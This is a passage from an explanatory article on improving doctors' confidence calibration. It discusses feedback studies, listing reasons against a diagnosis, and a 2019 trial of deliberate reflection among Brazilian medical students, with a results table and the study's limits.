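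The trial doesn't show that all feedback is useless to doctors, because the residents saw only the right answers. They weren't shown how often they were right when they felt sure, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did show their trainees. Kelly and Mandel cite several studies in which this more informative feedback improved calibration, including Benson and Önkal's *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (1992). A dozen cases would be too few to work out how often a doctor is right when sure, but a hospital could collect hundreds.

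### Listing reasons against a diagnosis

Calibration can also improve without feedback. When Koriat and colleagues had people write down reasons for and against each answer, calibration improved roughly as much as with 11 sessions of feedback. The exercise is meant to correct people's tendency to look for reasons on only one side, so it should suit specialists who know plenty of contrary facts but don't think of them.

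*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of a similar method with 61 final-year medical students in Brazil. The students had 30 seconds to diagnose each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. One group then spent three and a half minutes listing the features that supported and contradicted their diagnosis and each of two alternatives. The other group looked for medical terms in a word puzzle. Both groups then gave a final diagnosis.

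| | Reflection | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 46.0% | 40.5% |
| Right at the end | 49.7% | 38.4% |
| Final confidence | 64.3% | 58.9% |
| Final confidence–accuracy gap | 15 points | 20 points |

Reflection seems to have improved the students' diagnoses, though by less than the final 11-point difference in accuracy, because the reflection group started ahead. Its accuracy rose by about four points while the other group's fell by two. The two groups also differed in their final gap between confidence and accuracy, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers assigned students in whole groups, by clinical placement, instead of randomizing them individually, so other differences between the six groups may have affected the results.

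On the six harder photographs, the students who reflected were 59% confident but right only 23% of the time, which made them as overconfident as the other group. Reflection can bring neglected knowledge to mind, but a student who has never learned to tell a melanoma from a harmless mole has no contrary evidence to list.
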